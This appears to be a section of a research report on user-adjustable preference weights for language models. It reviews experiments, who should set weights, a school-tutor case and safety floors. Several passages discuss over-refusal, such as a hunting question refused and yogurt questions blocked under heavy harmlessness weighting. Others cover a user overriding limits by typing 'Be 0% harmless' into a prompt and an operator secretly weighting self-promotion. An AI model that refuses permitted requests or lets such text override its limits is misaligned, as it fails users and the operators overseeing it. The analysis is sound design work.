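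Developers could respond by turning the difference into weights. Womick and colleagues sort potential victims into four clusters: the environment, "the Othered", the powerful and the divine. A reward model could score harm to each cluster separately. A conservative might then choose four equal weights, and a liberal might put most of the weight on the first two.

This would reproduce many of the answers each side wants, but it treats a belief about vulnerability as a lack of concern. A liberal who thinks CEOs are hard to hurt may still care a great deal when someone does hurt one. A low weight on harm to the powerful would make the assistant discount that harm too. Beliefs about vulnerability can also change. When Womick and colleagues experimentally changed people's assumptions about vulnerability, those people's moral judgments changed too, but a saved weight would stay the same.

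### When priorities change with the situation

In the Chinese survey, 90.8% of patients said they would want to know about an early-stage cancer, compared with 60.5% for a terminal one. Fixed weights can still give different answers in different situations like these, because the scores in a weighted sum depend on the prompt. If the grandmother had a treatable cancer, Ben might score telling her now at 9 for honesty and 7 for kindness, and waiting at 7 and 4. With the same weights as before, telling her now would score 8.2 and waiting 5.8.

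The objection is stronger when the importance of the value itself changes. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports that people endorse the same moral value to different degrees depending on which group is involved. For example, a single weight on loyalty would not fit someone who demands it from colleagues but distrusts it in politicians.

People could save one weight vector for work and another for politics, but they would then have more weights to set. Software could also choose the weights for each prompt, as Meta-Aligner does, but then the user no longer chooses them. Kim and colleagues describe each value's strength with a single number and leave context-sensitive values to future work.

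A fixed weight isn't always a defect, though. People who notice that they demand fairness for their own party but not for the other may be glad to have an assistant that gives fairness the same weight for both.

### Values that people refuse to trade

In a weighted sum, enough of one attribute can make up for a loss of another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a high enough helpfulness score can offset a severe violation of safety or law. Sorensen and colleagues concede that their benchmark for trade-offs, like most of machine learning, is incompatible with the philosophical view that some values can't be traded off against others.

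A minimum score can express a refusal to go below some level, but it doesn't determine how to choose when two minimums conflict. An assistant still has to give some answer, so it needs some way of choosing. *The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts that a system must pick one policy, but argues that the choice then requires hidden weights, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision each time. If a user believes that two options can't be ranked, stating a weight is at best a practical way to get an answer.

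### Experiments with moral attributes

Few experiments test moral attributes at all, and the closest ones use target scores or instructions in words rather than reward weights. Adams and colleagues call their method few-shot comparative regression. It chooses between existing responses and needs no training:

1. For each attribute, a language model receives its definition, five similar questions with scored responses, and the new question with all its possible responses.
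2. It writes a sentence of reasoning about each response and scores it from 0 to 100. In one illustration, "It is better to break-up amicably and try to be friends" gets 83 for care, and burning all bridges gets 0.
3. A program picks the response whose scores lie closest to the user's targets.

The tests used 336 moral questions, with care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity as the attributes, and 500 HelpSteer2 prompts. A choice counted as correct if it was the response whose human labels were closest to the target. The main comparison method put the target into words, such as "Strongly demonstrates care", and had the model choose a response directly. The table shows average accuracy over targets that covered from one attribute to all of them. Random guessing between two responses would score 50%.

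| Attributes | Model | Target described in words | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral foundations | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Comparative regression did best in every comparison, but on moral questions it was still much closer to guessing than to perfect accuracy. A model more than twenty times larger gained 9.4 points on HelpSteer2 but only 0.8 on the moral questions. A likely reason is that the moral labels cancel out disagreement, and a better model can't predict a label that carries little information.

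Two models that ignored the target, one that chose responses directly and one reward model, did about as well as guessing on average. They tended to choose responses that scored high on every attribute. Describing the target in words reduced this bias but did not remove it, and the model had trouble choosing responses that scored low on every attribute. Comparative regression was about equally accurate for high and low targets.

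The method takes 131 seconds per moral question with the smaller model, compared with 8 for the simpler prompt. But once the model has scored the responses, a program can match them to a different user's targets almost immediately. Every attribute in a target counts equally, and Adams and colleagues suggest unequal weights as future work.

Results were more encouraging in medical triage. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) asked models which patient to treat, using six attributes: fairness, moral desert, utilitarianism, risk aversion, continuing care and keeping to protocol. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. Without instructions, the model chose to treat the thief first because his injuries were worse. When told to give moral desert high importance, it chose the other person first.

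Prompts like this raised average accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 75% on four models. The largest version of Kaleido, a model trained on human values, rights and duties, reached 83%. It was right every time on keeping to protocol but only 50% of the time on fairness. All the models' fairness scores move in steps of about eight points, which suggests that fairness was tested on very few decisions. More importantly, the models received one attribute at a time. The test shows that a prompt can make a model act on moral desert, but it didn't require anyone to decide how much moral desert should count against the severity of an injury.

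Kim and colleagues told ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, to answer as someone who strongly or slightly values, or strongly or slightly rejects, each of 32 values, rights and duties. For most rights, it was easier to increase the models' support than to reduce it, and their support for conformity hardly changed in either direction. When the researchers combined two similar values, the results roughly matched the requested strengths, but when the two values were opposed, one tended to dominate.

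Combining five values worked worse. One value was set to +2, two to +1, one to −1 and one to −2. The value at +2 largely determined the result, and the negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. When universalism had the top setting, prompting for slightly more conformity could even reduce it. A model given a detailed moral profile may therefore express little more than the user's first priority. These models were given the settings in words and had no special training on weights, so a weight-conditioned policy might do better.

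### Describing a perspective instead

A user can also describe a perspective, such as "a religious person who puts family first", and leave the model to work out what follows from it. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether models do this better if they reason in writing before answering.

The experiments used two tasks. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model receives a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a value or right. It must decide whether that value or right supports the action, opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, the model receives a US survey question and a group, such as liberals, and must predict the group's most common answer.

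The best method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each question, the model makes several attempts, each with several lines of reasoning and a final answer. An attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the dataset and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning. The table compares accuracy for Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 without additional training as a reference.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
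|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reasoning without extra training | 76.5% | 66.3% |
| Llama, reasoning without extra training | 62.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama, trained on answers only | 77.1% | 67.7% |
| Llama, trained on human-written reasoning | 78.7% | – |
| Llama, trained on reasoning from GPT-4.1 Mini | 76.9% | 65.8% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | **81.1%** | **72.3%** |

An earlier system that combined several models, Modular Pluralism, scored 63.3% on Value Kaleidoscope. Reinforcement learning needed only 10% to 30% as many examples as the other training methods to match their results. It also outperformed them on a second small model, Qwen2.5 7B, though it led training on answers alone by only 0.8 points on OpinionQA. When every type of answer counted equally on Value Kaleidoscope, GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than both trained models.

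The reasoning became harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues showed it to another model without naming the perspective and asked which answer it led to. The second model's guess matched the original answer 77% of the time on Value Kaleidoscope and 70% on OpinionQA, compared with 90% and 95% after training on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning. In all twenty mismatches they read, the reasoning considered more than one side. That may be good for pluralism, but it would make it harder for a user to see why the model reached its answer.

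"Verifiable" is also a weaker standard on OpinionQA than for a program that has to pass its tests, because the correct answer is whatever most members of a group said. A liberal who disagrees with most liberals gets the majority's answer, so views are still averaged within each group, which adjustable weights were supposed to avoid.

A description of one person avoids this better than a group label. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. On four large datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. They also predicted ratings better than demographic information did on four of the five datasets that included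 it. The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation is very informative.

For political opinions and judgments of toxic conversations, sorting people into eight shared descriptions worked about as well as giving each person their own. For hate speech and general moral judgments, the eight descriptions kept much less of the information. A short list of moral outlooks might therefore serve people reasonably well on political questions but poorly on moral ones.

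Numerical value profiles can also help. Kim and colleagues built one for each of 22 US groups from 5% of the OpinionQA data, then put it into the prompt. Compared with prompts that gave only the group's name, average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.1% on Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% on Phi-4, and from 56.8% to 59.1% on GLM-4. The profiles came from the groups' own answers, so some of the gain reflects extra information rather than the use of numbers.

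None of these experiments gave one model a person's weights and another model the same person's description, so they don't settle which works better. Weights and descriptions also serve different purposes. Value Kaleidoscope asks whether the right to life supports stealing food for orphans, and separately whether property rights oppose it. Answering both correctly doesn't determine what a model should advise, and weights could fill that gap by setting how much each value counts.

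A written description can express things that weights can't. Ben could write that silence isn't lying, that his family protects the dying from bad news, and that he wants complete honesty about everything else. This explains how he interprets honesty and how that changes with the situation. But if he writes only that kindness matters more than honesty when someone is dying, he hasn't said how much more. The model has to infer the amount, and it will be hard for Ben or anyone else to check whether the inference is right.

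## Developers, operators or users: who should set the weights

Ben, one of the cousins with a dying grandmother, can give kindness more weight only if somebody has already built a kindness score, decided what counts as kind and let him change the weight. It is easy to skip over this and say that users of adjustable models decide for themselves. In most systems they make only the last of five decisions:

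1. which attributes get scores of their own
2. how raters and reward models score them
3. what range of weights the system accepts
4. which weights apply by default
5. which weights within the range a particular person gets

The table shows who makes each decision in two systems from earlier sections.

| Decision | Directional preference alignment | ChatGPT's Characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Wang and colleagues: helpfulness and verbosity | OpenAI: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, emojis |
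| Scoring | Wang and colleagues, using ratings by people and GPT-4 | OpenAI, by undisclosed means |
| Range | Wang and colleagues: an eighth of a circle in training | OpenAI: More, Default or Less |
| Default | None, since the user enters a direction | OpenAI |
| Value | The user | The user |

Earlier decisions can leave the user's choice of weights without any effect. Of the answers A, B and C from the first section, B has the highest weighted sum whenever helpfulness has between 3/7 and 2/3 of the weight. If the developer accepts only helpfulness weights from 0.45 to 0.65, every user gets B wherever they set the slider.

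### Who may change what today

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. (It uses "developers" for the businesses that build on the model, which this report calls operators.) Root rules come first. Only OpenAI writes them, and neither operators nor users can override them. OpenAI's system rules, which can vary with the product or the user's age, come next, followed by operators' instructions and then users' requests. Most of the rest of the document consists of defaults that operators and users can change.

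Suppose a bank tells its assistant to keep answers under 100 words. A customer who wants a longer explanation won't get one, because the bank's instruction outranks the request. If the bank has said nothing about length, the customer's request replaces OpenAI's default.

OpenAI also distinguishes what people ask for from what they seem to want. Some defaults change only on explicit request. Weaker ones, called guidelines, also change in response to hints, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't have to add that swearing is fine. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports two new restrictions on hints. A preference that the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, and the model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. Methods that infer weights from behavior therefore shouldn't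 let a long history of liking detailed answers outweigh a request for a short one.

OpenAI is stricter about points of view. Users and operators can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model shouldn't infer that they want one just from what it thinks they would like to hear.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec allowed numerical settings only in messages from OpenAI or operators. The only setting in development was a maximum length, and the document did not include a preference vector. If preference weights were set the same way, a user's numbers would reach the model only if the operator passed them on. A user could still type percentages into the chat, but the model would treat them as an ordinary request.

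*Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes a similar arrangement for its Claude models. Within Anthropic's usage policies and a set of hard constraints, operators can adjust Claude's defaults, restrict what it does, and widen or narrow what users may change. Users then choose within what the operator allows. A school could, for example, give teachers permissions that pupils don't have.

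The US government treats a value judgment differently when the user has asked for it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers of those models must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user prompts them or can readily access them. The order covers only federal purchases. On a plain reading, a civil servant could set a high weight on equality or liberty, but a developer who hid the same weight in the default would break the rule. A default that users can see and change is probably acceptable, though the wording is ambiguous.

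OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules cover what people can change while using a model, but each company still chooses the attributes and how to score them in training. The models also may not always follow the written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

### The case for users

Changing a brevity weight mainly affects answers that only the user who changed it will read. That user knows best whether the answers suit them, and a setting that suits them doesn't harm anyone else. Letting users set their own weights also means that developers don't have to find the answer that benefits people most on average, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proved can't, in general, be determined from comparisons alone.

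Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, list autonomy and respect for different values among the benefits of fitting a model to one person. Their example is WebGPT, an OpenAI research system that drew mainly on Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A person planning a wedding in Lagos or Jaipur would have to correct it. Kirk and colleagues also expect personalization to include more people, such as speakers of neglected dialects and people whose disabilities affect how they communicate.

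People whom the default suits badly gain the most from setting the weights themselves, but they also have to do the most work. Kirk and colleagues worry that minority communities could bear the burden of adapting systems that already suit everyone else. Developers therefore still need to choose a good default, even when users have the final choice.

The main objection to letting users set the weights is that they can choose weights that harm themselves or others. Kirk and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a person favors answers that confirm what they already believe, and the system responds with more of them. If this happens to many people, Kirk and colleagues expect groups to drift apart and lose a shared picture of the world. They also expect a very useful personalized model to encourage dependency, especially if the company earns more from heavier use.

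Kirk and colleagues' list of risks is a reasonable guide to what to watch for, but it is weak evidence that those risks will materialize. They wrote it when few personalized language models existed, and they drew heavily on research into social media and recommender systems. They deliberately don't rank the risks by probability or severity. Polarization also seems an unlikely result of letting people choose whether answers use bullet points.

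How much harm users can do depends mostly on which attributes they control. Turning up brevity makes answers shorter, but Panacea's ten attributes also included sycophancy, and a user who turns that up will be told they are right even when they are wrong. A developer who doesn't want this can take the choice away from users by leaving sycophancy out of the attributes, or by keeping it as a score that training always pushes down.

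The risks also depend on how the system learns the weights. Kirk and colleagues think that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system infers people's traits, while explicit feedback ratings do more to reinforce people's existing choices. Weights that users type in avoid most of the profiling, since the system needs only the numbers.

People can also choose weights that they would later regret, and Kirk and colleagues don't assume that personalization gives people what they would endorse on reflection. OpenAI rejects a paternalistic response to such regret in the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as though the user had already decided against sending it. For weights, a fair equivalent would be to show people what a setting changes and then apply the setting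 they chose, even if the system thinks they should have chosen another.

### The case for operators

Operators know what their service is for. Dong and colleagues defend SteerLM's toxicity setting by arguing that game characters should sometimes be nasty, and that people testing a model's safety need to provoke bad answers. The same setting would make no sense in a bank's chatbot. A developer that serves both a game studio and a bank can't choose one setting that suits both, but each operator can easily choose its own. Operators also deal with the complaints, and often the legal consequences, when their service gives bad advice.

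Dong and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could misuse the attribute settings. They suggest letting users control only a subset of the attributes unless they can show an acceptable use for the others. More generally, they prefer giving "developers" explicit control over a model's value system to imposing one that can't be adjusted. These developers are people who build on the model, so this is an argument for operator control. The paper opens by promising to empower end users, but they would get whichever controls the operator passed on to them.

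OpenAI also gives operators broad latitude. It argued in 2025 that operators who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors in an open market.

That argument works only if users can see what the operator has done and can go elsewhere. OpenAI itself notes that users may not know about an operator's instructions, and that the two may have different goals. Hidden weights make this worse because even a small one can change the answer. Take the person who gives helpfulness 0.8 and brevity 0.2, for whom A scores 7.6 and B 6.8. Suppose the operator secretly reserves a tenth of the total weight for promoting its own products, and that A scores 1 on this attribute and B scores 9:

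A = 0.9 × 7.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.94

B = 0.9 × 6.8 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.02

The person now gets B. C can't win, since it would score below 5 even with a 10 for promotion. The slider still works and B is a good answer, so nothing looks wrong. The person would notice the difference only by comparing many answers from this service with answers from another.

Operators have a good claim to set default weights and narrow the range users can choose from on their own service, provided users can find out what those defaults and limits are. Their claim is weaker when the users are employees, patients or pupils, who often can't choose a different service.

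### The case for developers

The developer is best placed to know what the scores measure. An operator that sees a slider labelled "harmlessness" has no reason to suspect that high settings make the model refuse questions about yogurt, as happened with models trained on the HH-RLHF conversations. It also won't know that helpfulness and correctness are almost impossible to separate in HelpSteer2's ratings, or that some weights lie outside the training range. The developer can test for these problems once, whereas each operator would have to repeat the work and would probably skip it.

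Outer limits are also more useful when they are consistent across operators. If each operator could decide whether to allow a negative weight on harmlessness, someone who wanted dangerous advice would only need to find one permissive product.

The argument from accountability is more mixed. Outsiders can check a developer's rules if the developer publishes them. Mowshowitz compared versions of OpenAI's rules and found that the company had moved its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the root level, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. He also reports an opinion from Claude Opus that this changes little in practice, because users could already do much the same. Publication made the change visible, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

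The objection to leaving everything to developers is that a few companies would decide how hundreds of millions of people get advice. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers have typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who worked under guidelines written by a few researchers. OpenAI itself warned in its 2023 statement *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* that if it tried to settle all the limits alone, it would break its commitment to avoid concentrating power.

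Developers also have their own interests. One of the three goals in the 2025 Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. This is a normal goal for a company, but it could lead a developer to give harmlessness too much weight, because newspapers might report a dangerous answer but probably won't report a thousand unnecessary refusals.

Deciding which attributes count as mere style is a less obvious power. In October 2026 OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style could follow people's preferences, but users had no vote on what counted as style. Mowshowitz objects that the material OpenAI cut back included loving humanity and being curious, which he says are not matters of style. If he is right, OpenAI has given users control over some of the model's character as well as its formatting. Otherwise, it had been imposing its own taste on everyone.

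### Asking the public

Ranges and defaults apply to many people at once, so a private choice can't settle them, but the public could help set them. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI proposed that users customize their AI within limits that society defines, and that many of the decisions about defaults and hard limits be made collectively. It later gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic methods. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed some of the text where the two differed.

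Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI asked members of the public where they disagree with the new balance in its October 2026 revision. An open invitation like this can reveal problems nobody at the company had thought of, but it is a poor way to measure public opinion because respondents tend to be people who already care about AI.

Even after a perfect survey, someone still has to combine conflicting preferences. Suppose three people say the minimum weight on harmlessness should be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.3 and the median is 0.2. If the third person exaggerates and answers 0.9, the average rises to 0.4 but the median stays at 0.2. The median would also win a majority vote against any alternative if everyone prefers a minimum closer to their own answer. This usually stops being true when people vote on several attributes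 together. There may then be no option that beats all the others, and the result depends on the voting rule the organizers picked.

The organizers of a survey also choose whom to ask. In the Chinese survey about terminal cancer, patients were far more likely than families to want the patient told the truth. A developer that surveyed patients could therefore choose the opposite default from one that surveyed families. A global survey would have the same problem on a larger scale, and a single worldwide default would still go against people's preferences in many countries.

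Public surveys on default weights should probably ask about particular answers. PRISM participants rated nearly every attribute as important, and asking the public how much honesty should count would probably produce similarly uniform ratings. Asking which of two answers a medical assistant should give by default is more likely to show what people would accept.

Public input works best for setting each weight's range and default, where a shared decision is unavoidable. It could also help in choosing attributes, since people can point out ones a developer has overlooked. It makes less sense for the final value, because there is no reason for a majority to decide how long one user's answers should be.

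### A school tutoring service

Suppose a company builds a mathematics tutor on a developer's model and sells it to a school for its 13-year-old students. The company is the operator and the students are the usual users, but the school, teachers and parents also have a stake in how the weights are set.

A pupil asks for help with 3x + 5 = 20. The tutor can give the full solution, show the next step, or ask a leading question. In this constructed example, each answer has one score for learning and another for speed, meaning how quickly the pupil can finish. The last three columns give each answer's weighted sum for different weights on learning, with the rest of the weight on speed.

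| Answer | Learning | Speed | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.6 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 2 | 10 | **7.6** | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Next step | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | **6.6** | 6.8 |
| Leading question | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.2 | **7.6** |

The full solution wins when learning has less than 4/9 of the weight, and the leading question wins when it has more than 2/3.

Teachers and the company should choose the attributes together. A general reward model probably has no score for how much work an answer leaves to the pupil, and its helpfulness score may well favor answers that give the full solution. The teachers might ask for learning, speed, reading level, length and encouragement. Correctness also needs a score, but its weight should be fixed because no pupil benefits from a less correct tutor.

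Teachers should score the sample answers, since they know what helps a 13-year-old learn. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personalized tutors could adapt to neurodiverse pupils, so some of the scorers should be teachers who work with these pupils. The developer then trains the reward model and checks what each slider changes. Encouragement needs particular care because the warmth study found that warmer models were more likely to accept a user's wrong answer, and a discouraged pupil who has written x = 6 needs to hear that it's wrong.

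The developer should set the outer limits on the weights, including protections for children that neither the company nor the school can remove. OpenAI already allows age-dependent rules, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified how its models should handle relationships with teenagers. Dependency is a concern because a warm, always-available tutor could replace friends.

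Within those limits, the school should set the range for the weight on learning after asking parents and pupils. If the range were 0.5 to 0.9, the model would not give the full solution to this equation at any setting. A teacher could lower the minimum to 0.3 while the class checks finished work, because pupils need a full solution then.

The teacher should also set the default, which might be 0.6 for most of the class. Many pupils will never open the settings, so the default has to suit them.

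The pupil can then choose the weight on learning. A pupil who wants more of a challenge can raise it to 0.8 and get leading questions. Pupils can also choose the reading level and length freely, since these choices affect hardly anyone else. The tutor shouldn't on its own lower the weight on learning when a pupil seems impatient, because most 13-year-olds are impatient when they have homework.

History lessons would be harder. A pupil studying the Spanish Civil War could ask how a Catholic or a socialist historian would tell the story, and the tutor should answer. But it shouldn't choose a perspective based on information about the pupil's family. Kirk and colleagues warn that people haven't consented to this kind of categorization and that it often oversimplifies who they are. Parents may still dislike the default account, and adjusting the weights won't resolve that. They should be able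 to complain to the school, as they would about a textbook.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that personalized tutoring could narrow the gap between families who can pay for private lessons and those who can't, though it could widen the gap between schools if only some can afford it. Pupils have to use the tutor their school has bought, so competition protects them only if the school chooses carefully. The company that sells the tutor may earn more when pupils spend longer on it, and could be tempted to give engagement some weight. The school's contract should therefore require the company to disclose every attribute that has a weight, including any that users can't adjust.

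## What limits should bound the weights

A user who puts most of the weight on harmlessness can still get a harmful answer. Suppose a user with weights of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness asks how to open a neighbor's locked shed. The model can refuse, suggest asking the neighbor, or explain how to pick the lock. The scores below are invented for this example.

| Answer | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Weighted sum |
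|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 9 | 1 | 7.2 + 0.2 = 7.4 |
| Suggestion to ask the neighbor | 8 | 4 | 6.4 + 0.8 = 7.2 |
| Lock-picking instructions | 7 | 10 | 5.6 + 2.0 = **7.6** |

The instructions score highest because nine extra points of helpfulness add 1.8 to the weighted sum, while two lost points of harmlessness subtract only 1.6. A floor of 8 on harmlessness rules out the instructions, and the refusal has the higher sum of the two remaining answers. The weights still matter above the floor, since a user with equal weights would get the suggestion to ask the neighbor, which scores 6, while the refusal scores 5.

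Requiring a high weight on harmlessness could give the same protection, but it can also make the model refuse innocent requests. The refusal scores higher than the instructions once harmlessness has more than 9/11 of the weight, or about 0.82, so a minimum of 0.9 would work here. But suppose another user has forgotten the code to their own suitcase, and a refusal scores (10, 1) while a full answer scores (9, 9). At 0.9, the refusal wins by 9.1 to 9.0. With a floor of 8 and the original weights, the full answer is allowed and wins by 9.0 to 8.2. A minimum weight of 0.85 would handle both questions, but the developer would need to see the scores to know that, and the next question would have a different cutoff.

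Both problems appeared in a real model, MAESTRO, when Lee and colleagues asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, elk, moose and bear, and mentioned no laws or licenses. With equal weights, it gave a similar list but told the user to check local regulations and get the proper licenses and equipment. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

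Hunting deer with a license is legal in many places, so the refusal was needless. The first answer left out a warning that would have taken one sentence. The middle answer is probably better than the other two, even for most people who would choose an extreme setting. The developers picked this single example, so it doesn't show how often either problem occurs.

A floor on harmlessness could bring back the warning, but it wouldn't prevent the refusal. Preventing the refusal would also require a floor on helpfulness, and the two floors can conflict. If answers about the shed must score at least 8 on harmlessness and 5 on helpfulness, none of the three answers meets both floors, so the developer has to decide in advance which one to relax.

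### Ways to limit a control

The simplest limit is to give users no control over an attribute. Dong and colleagues excluded hate speech, personal data and answers in the wrong language from SteerLM's seven adjustable attributes, but included toxicity, violence and inappropriateness.

Withholding a control doesn't remove the behavior, however. Dong and colleagues trained on all the released conversations, so any hateful answers stayed in the training data without a hate-speech label. Those answers probably had high toxicity ratings, and if so, a user who sets toxicity to 9 is asking for text like them. Keeping the hate-speech label during training and fixing it at zero for every user would have been safer. The model could then have learned from the bad examples what to avoid, as it did with low-quality answers.

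A service could also offer a control but restrict its range. As directional preference alignment showed, leaving some weights out of training doesn't stop users from entering them, so a program has to check the numbers before they reach the model. This is easy when the weights have their own input, but harder for a model like MAESTRO, which reads its weights as ordinary text. The service could write "80% harmless" at the top of the prompt, and the user could add "Be 0% harmless" further down. The separate channel that Castillo and colleagues built would prevent this.

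Range limits also have to cover combinations of attributes. A user who can't lower harmlessness directly may be able to raise another attribute that tends to reduce it, such as toxicity or a taste for shocking jokes. Testing each weight separately would miss this.

A third approach, which Dong and colleagues suggest, sets different limits for different users. A game studio that showed an acceptable use could turn up toxicity, while the same control stayed hidden in a homework app. This allows legitimate uses that a general ban would prevent, but somebody has to check the claims, and Dong and colleagues don't say how. Someone who stole a studio's password could also turn up toxicity.

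Finally, a separate program can score each finished answer and block those below the floor. Of these limits, only this one is applied directly to the text the user will read. The program will still miss some harmful answers and block some acceptable ones. Suppose 2% of a million answers are harmful, and the program catches 90% of them but also blocks 1% of the acceptable ones. It would block 18,000 harmful answers, miss 2,000, and block 9,800 acceptable ones.

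### Where the zero point comes from

All floors depend on the underlying scores, and many harm scores come from comparisons between answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between two scores affects the predicted choice. Adding five points to every answer's score leaves all predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone can't establish which score separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

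Safe RLHF, an influential method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. It then maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below zero. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the cost model can give a positive score, meaning unsafe, to an answer that people labelled safe because it is slightly more harmful than another safe answer. The paper also finds that the cost model is too sensitive to alarming keywords and not sensitive enough to an answer's meaning. It proposes training the cost model on labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe on its own, not relative to another answer.

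A floor based on a score that reacts to keywords would block a nurse's question about a lethal dose and might allow a politely worded plan to poison someone. It could also extend the yogurt refusals found in MAESTRO's held-out scoring to every user, not only those with a high weight on harmlessness.

### Training a model to respect a floor

Checking finished answers wastes work if the model often writes ones that fail, so developers can also build floors into training. The 2025 method MOPO, introduced in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, maximizes one primary attribute while keeping the others above set minimums. It works directly from people's choices between answers and needs no reward model. Let p(y) be the probability that response y beats a comparison response on the primary attribute, and q(y) the same probability for a second attribute. Training then solves

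maximize E[p(y)] − τ × (drift from the starting model), subject to E[q(y)] ≥ b.

Here b is the floor and τ sets the strength of the drift penalty. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^((p(y) + λq(y))/τ).

The number λ sets the penalty for falling short on the second attribute. If the average of q is below the floor, the program raises λ, and if it is above, the program lowers λ, though never below zero. The expression p + λq is a weighted sum with weights in the ratio 1 to λ. So training with a floor still uses weights, but the program finds the weight that meets the developer's minimum.

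The full procedure repeats four updates:

1. It estimates q pessimistically, by giving extra importance to training examples on which the second attribute does badly. A small dataset could otherwise make the model look safer than it is.
2. It adjusts λ using that pessimistic estimate.
3. It trains the model to imitate recorded responses, giving more influence to those that the formula favors.
4. Every 500 steps, it replaces the starting model with a recent version of the policy and resets the floor to 99.95% of what that version achieved.

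The last update resets the floor based on the model's own record, because the developers don't know the right threshold in advance. This stops the second attribute from getting much worse. About twenty resets over 10,000 steps could lower the floor by roughly 1% in total. But a model that starts out unsafe can satisfy this floor without becoming safe. A developer who wants to require a particular level of safety would have to fix b and accept that training might fail to reach it.

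The table gives average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order, on three open models. MOPO treated helpfulness as the primary attribute. PARM takes the user's weights as input.

| Starting model | Rewards-in-Context | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

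MOPO did best on both attributes with Zephyr and had the highest helpfulness with Llama, while PARM was slightly ahead on Mistral. Many of these gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. When the developers added humor as a third attribute, MOPO scored lower than PARM on harmlessness with all five models. On Zephyr, for example, MOPO scored higher on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humor (0.22 against 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23). These are good results for balancing attributes, but they give little reason to rely on MOPO for safety.

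MOPO also has users pick one attribute to maximize instead of setting weights, because its developers doubt that people know what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means. The model has a separate output layer for each attribute, and the floors keep the other attributes from falling too low. Picking an attribute is easier than using a slider, but users can't ask for a small increase in one attribute, such as humor.

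### Safe on average

MOPO's floor applies to an average over many responses. In the shed example, suppose a policy maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average harmlessness at 8 or more. It could always suggest asking the neighbor, which gives (8, 4). But it does better by refusing half the time and giving lock-picking instructions the other half, which averages (8, 5.5). The best policy under this floor therefore tells every second person how to break into the shed, although an acceptable answer was available every time. (The matching λ is 4.5, which puts 9/11 of the weight on harmlessness. That is the weight at which the refusal and the instructions tied.)

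MOPO's length test has the same limitation. Answers had to stay between a minimum and a maximum length, and the average length fell within that range in every case. But answers could average 150 words even if half had 50 words and half had 250.

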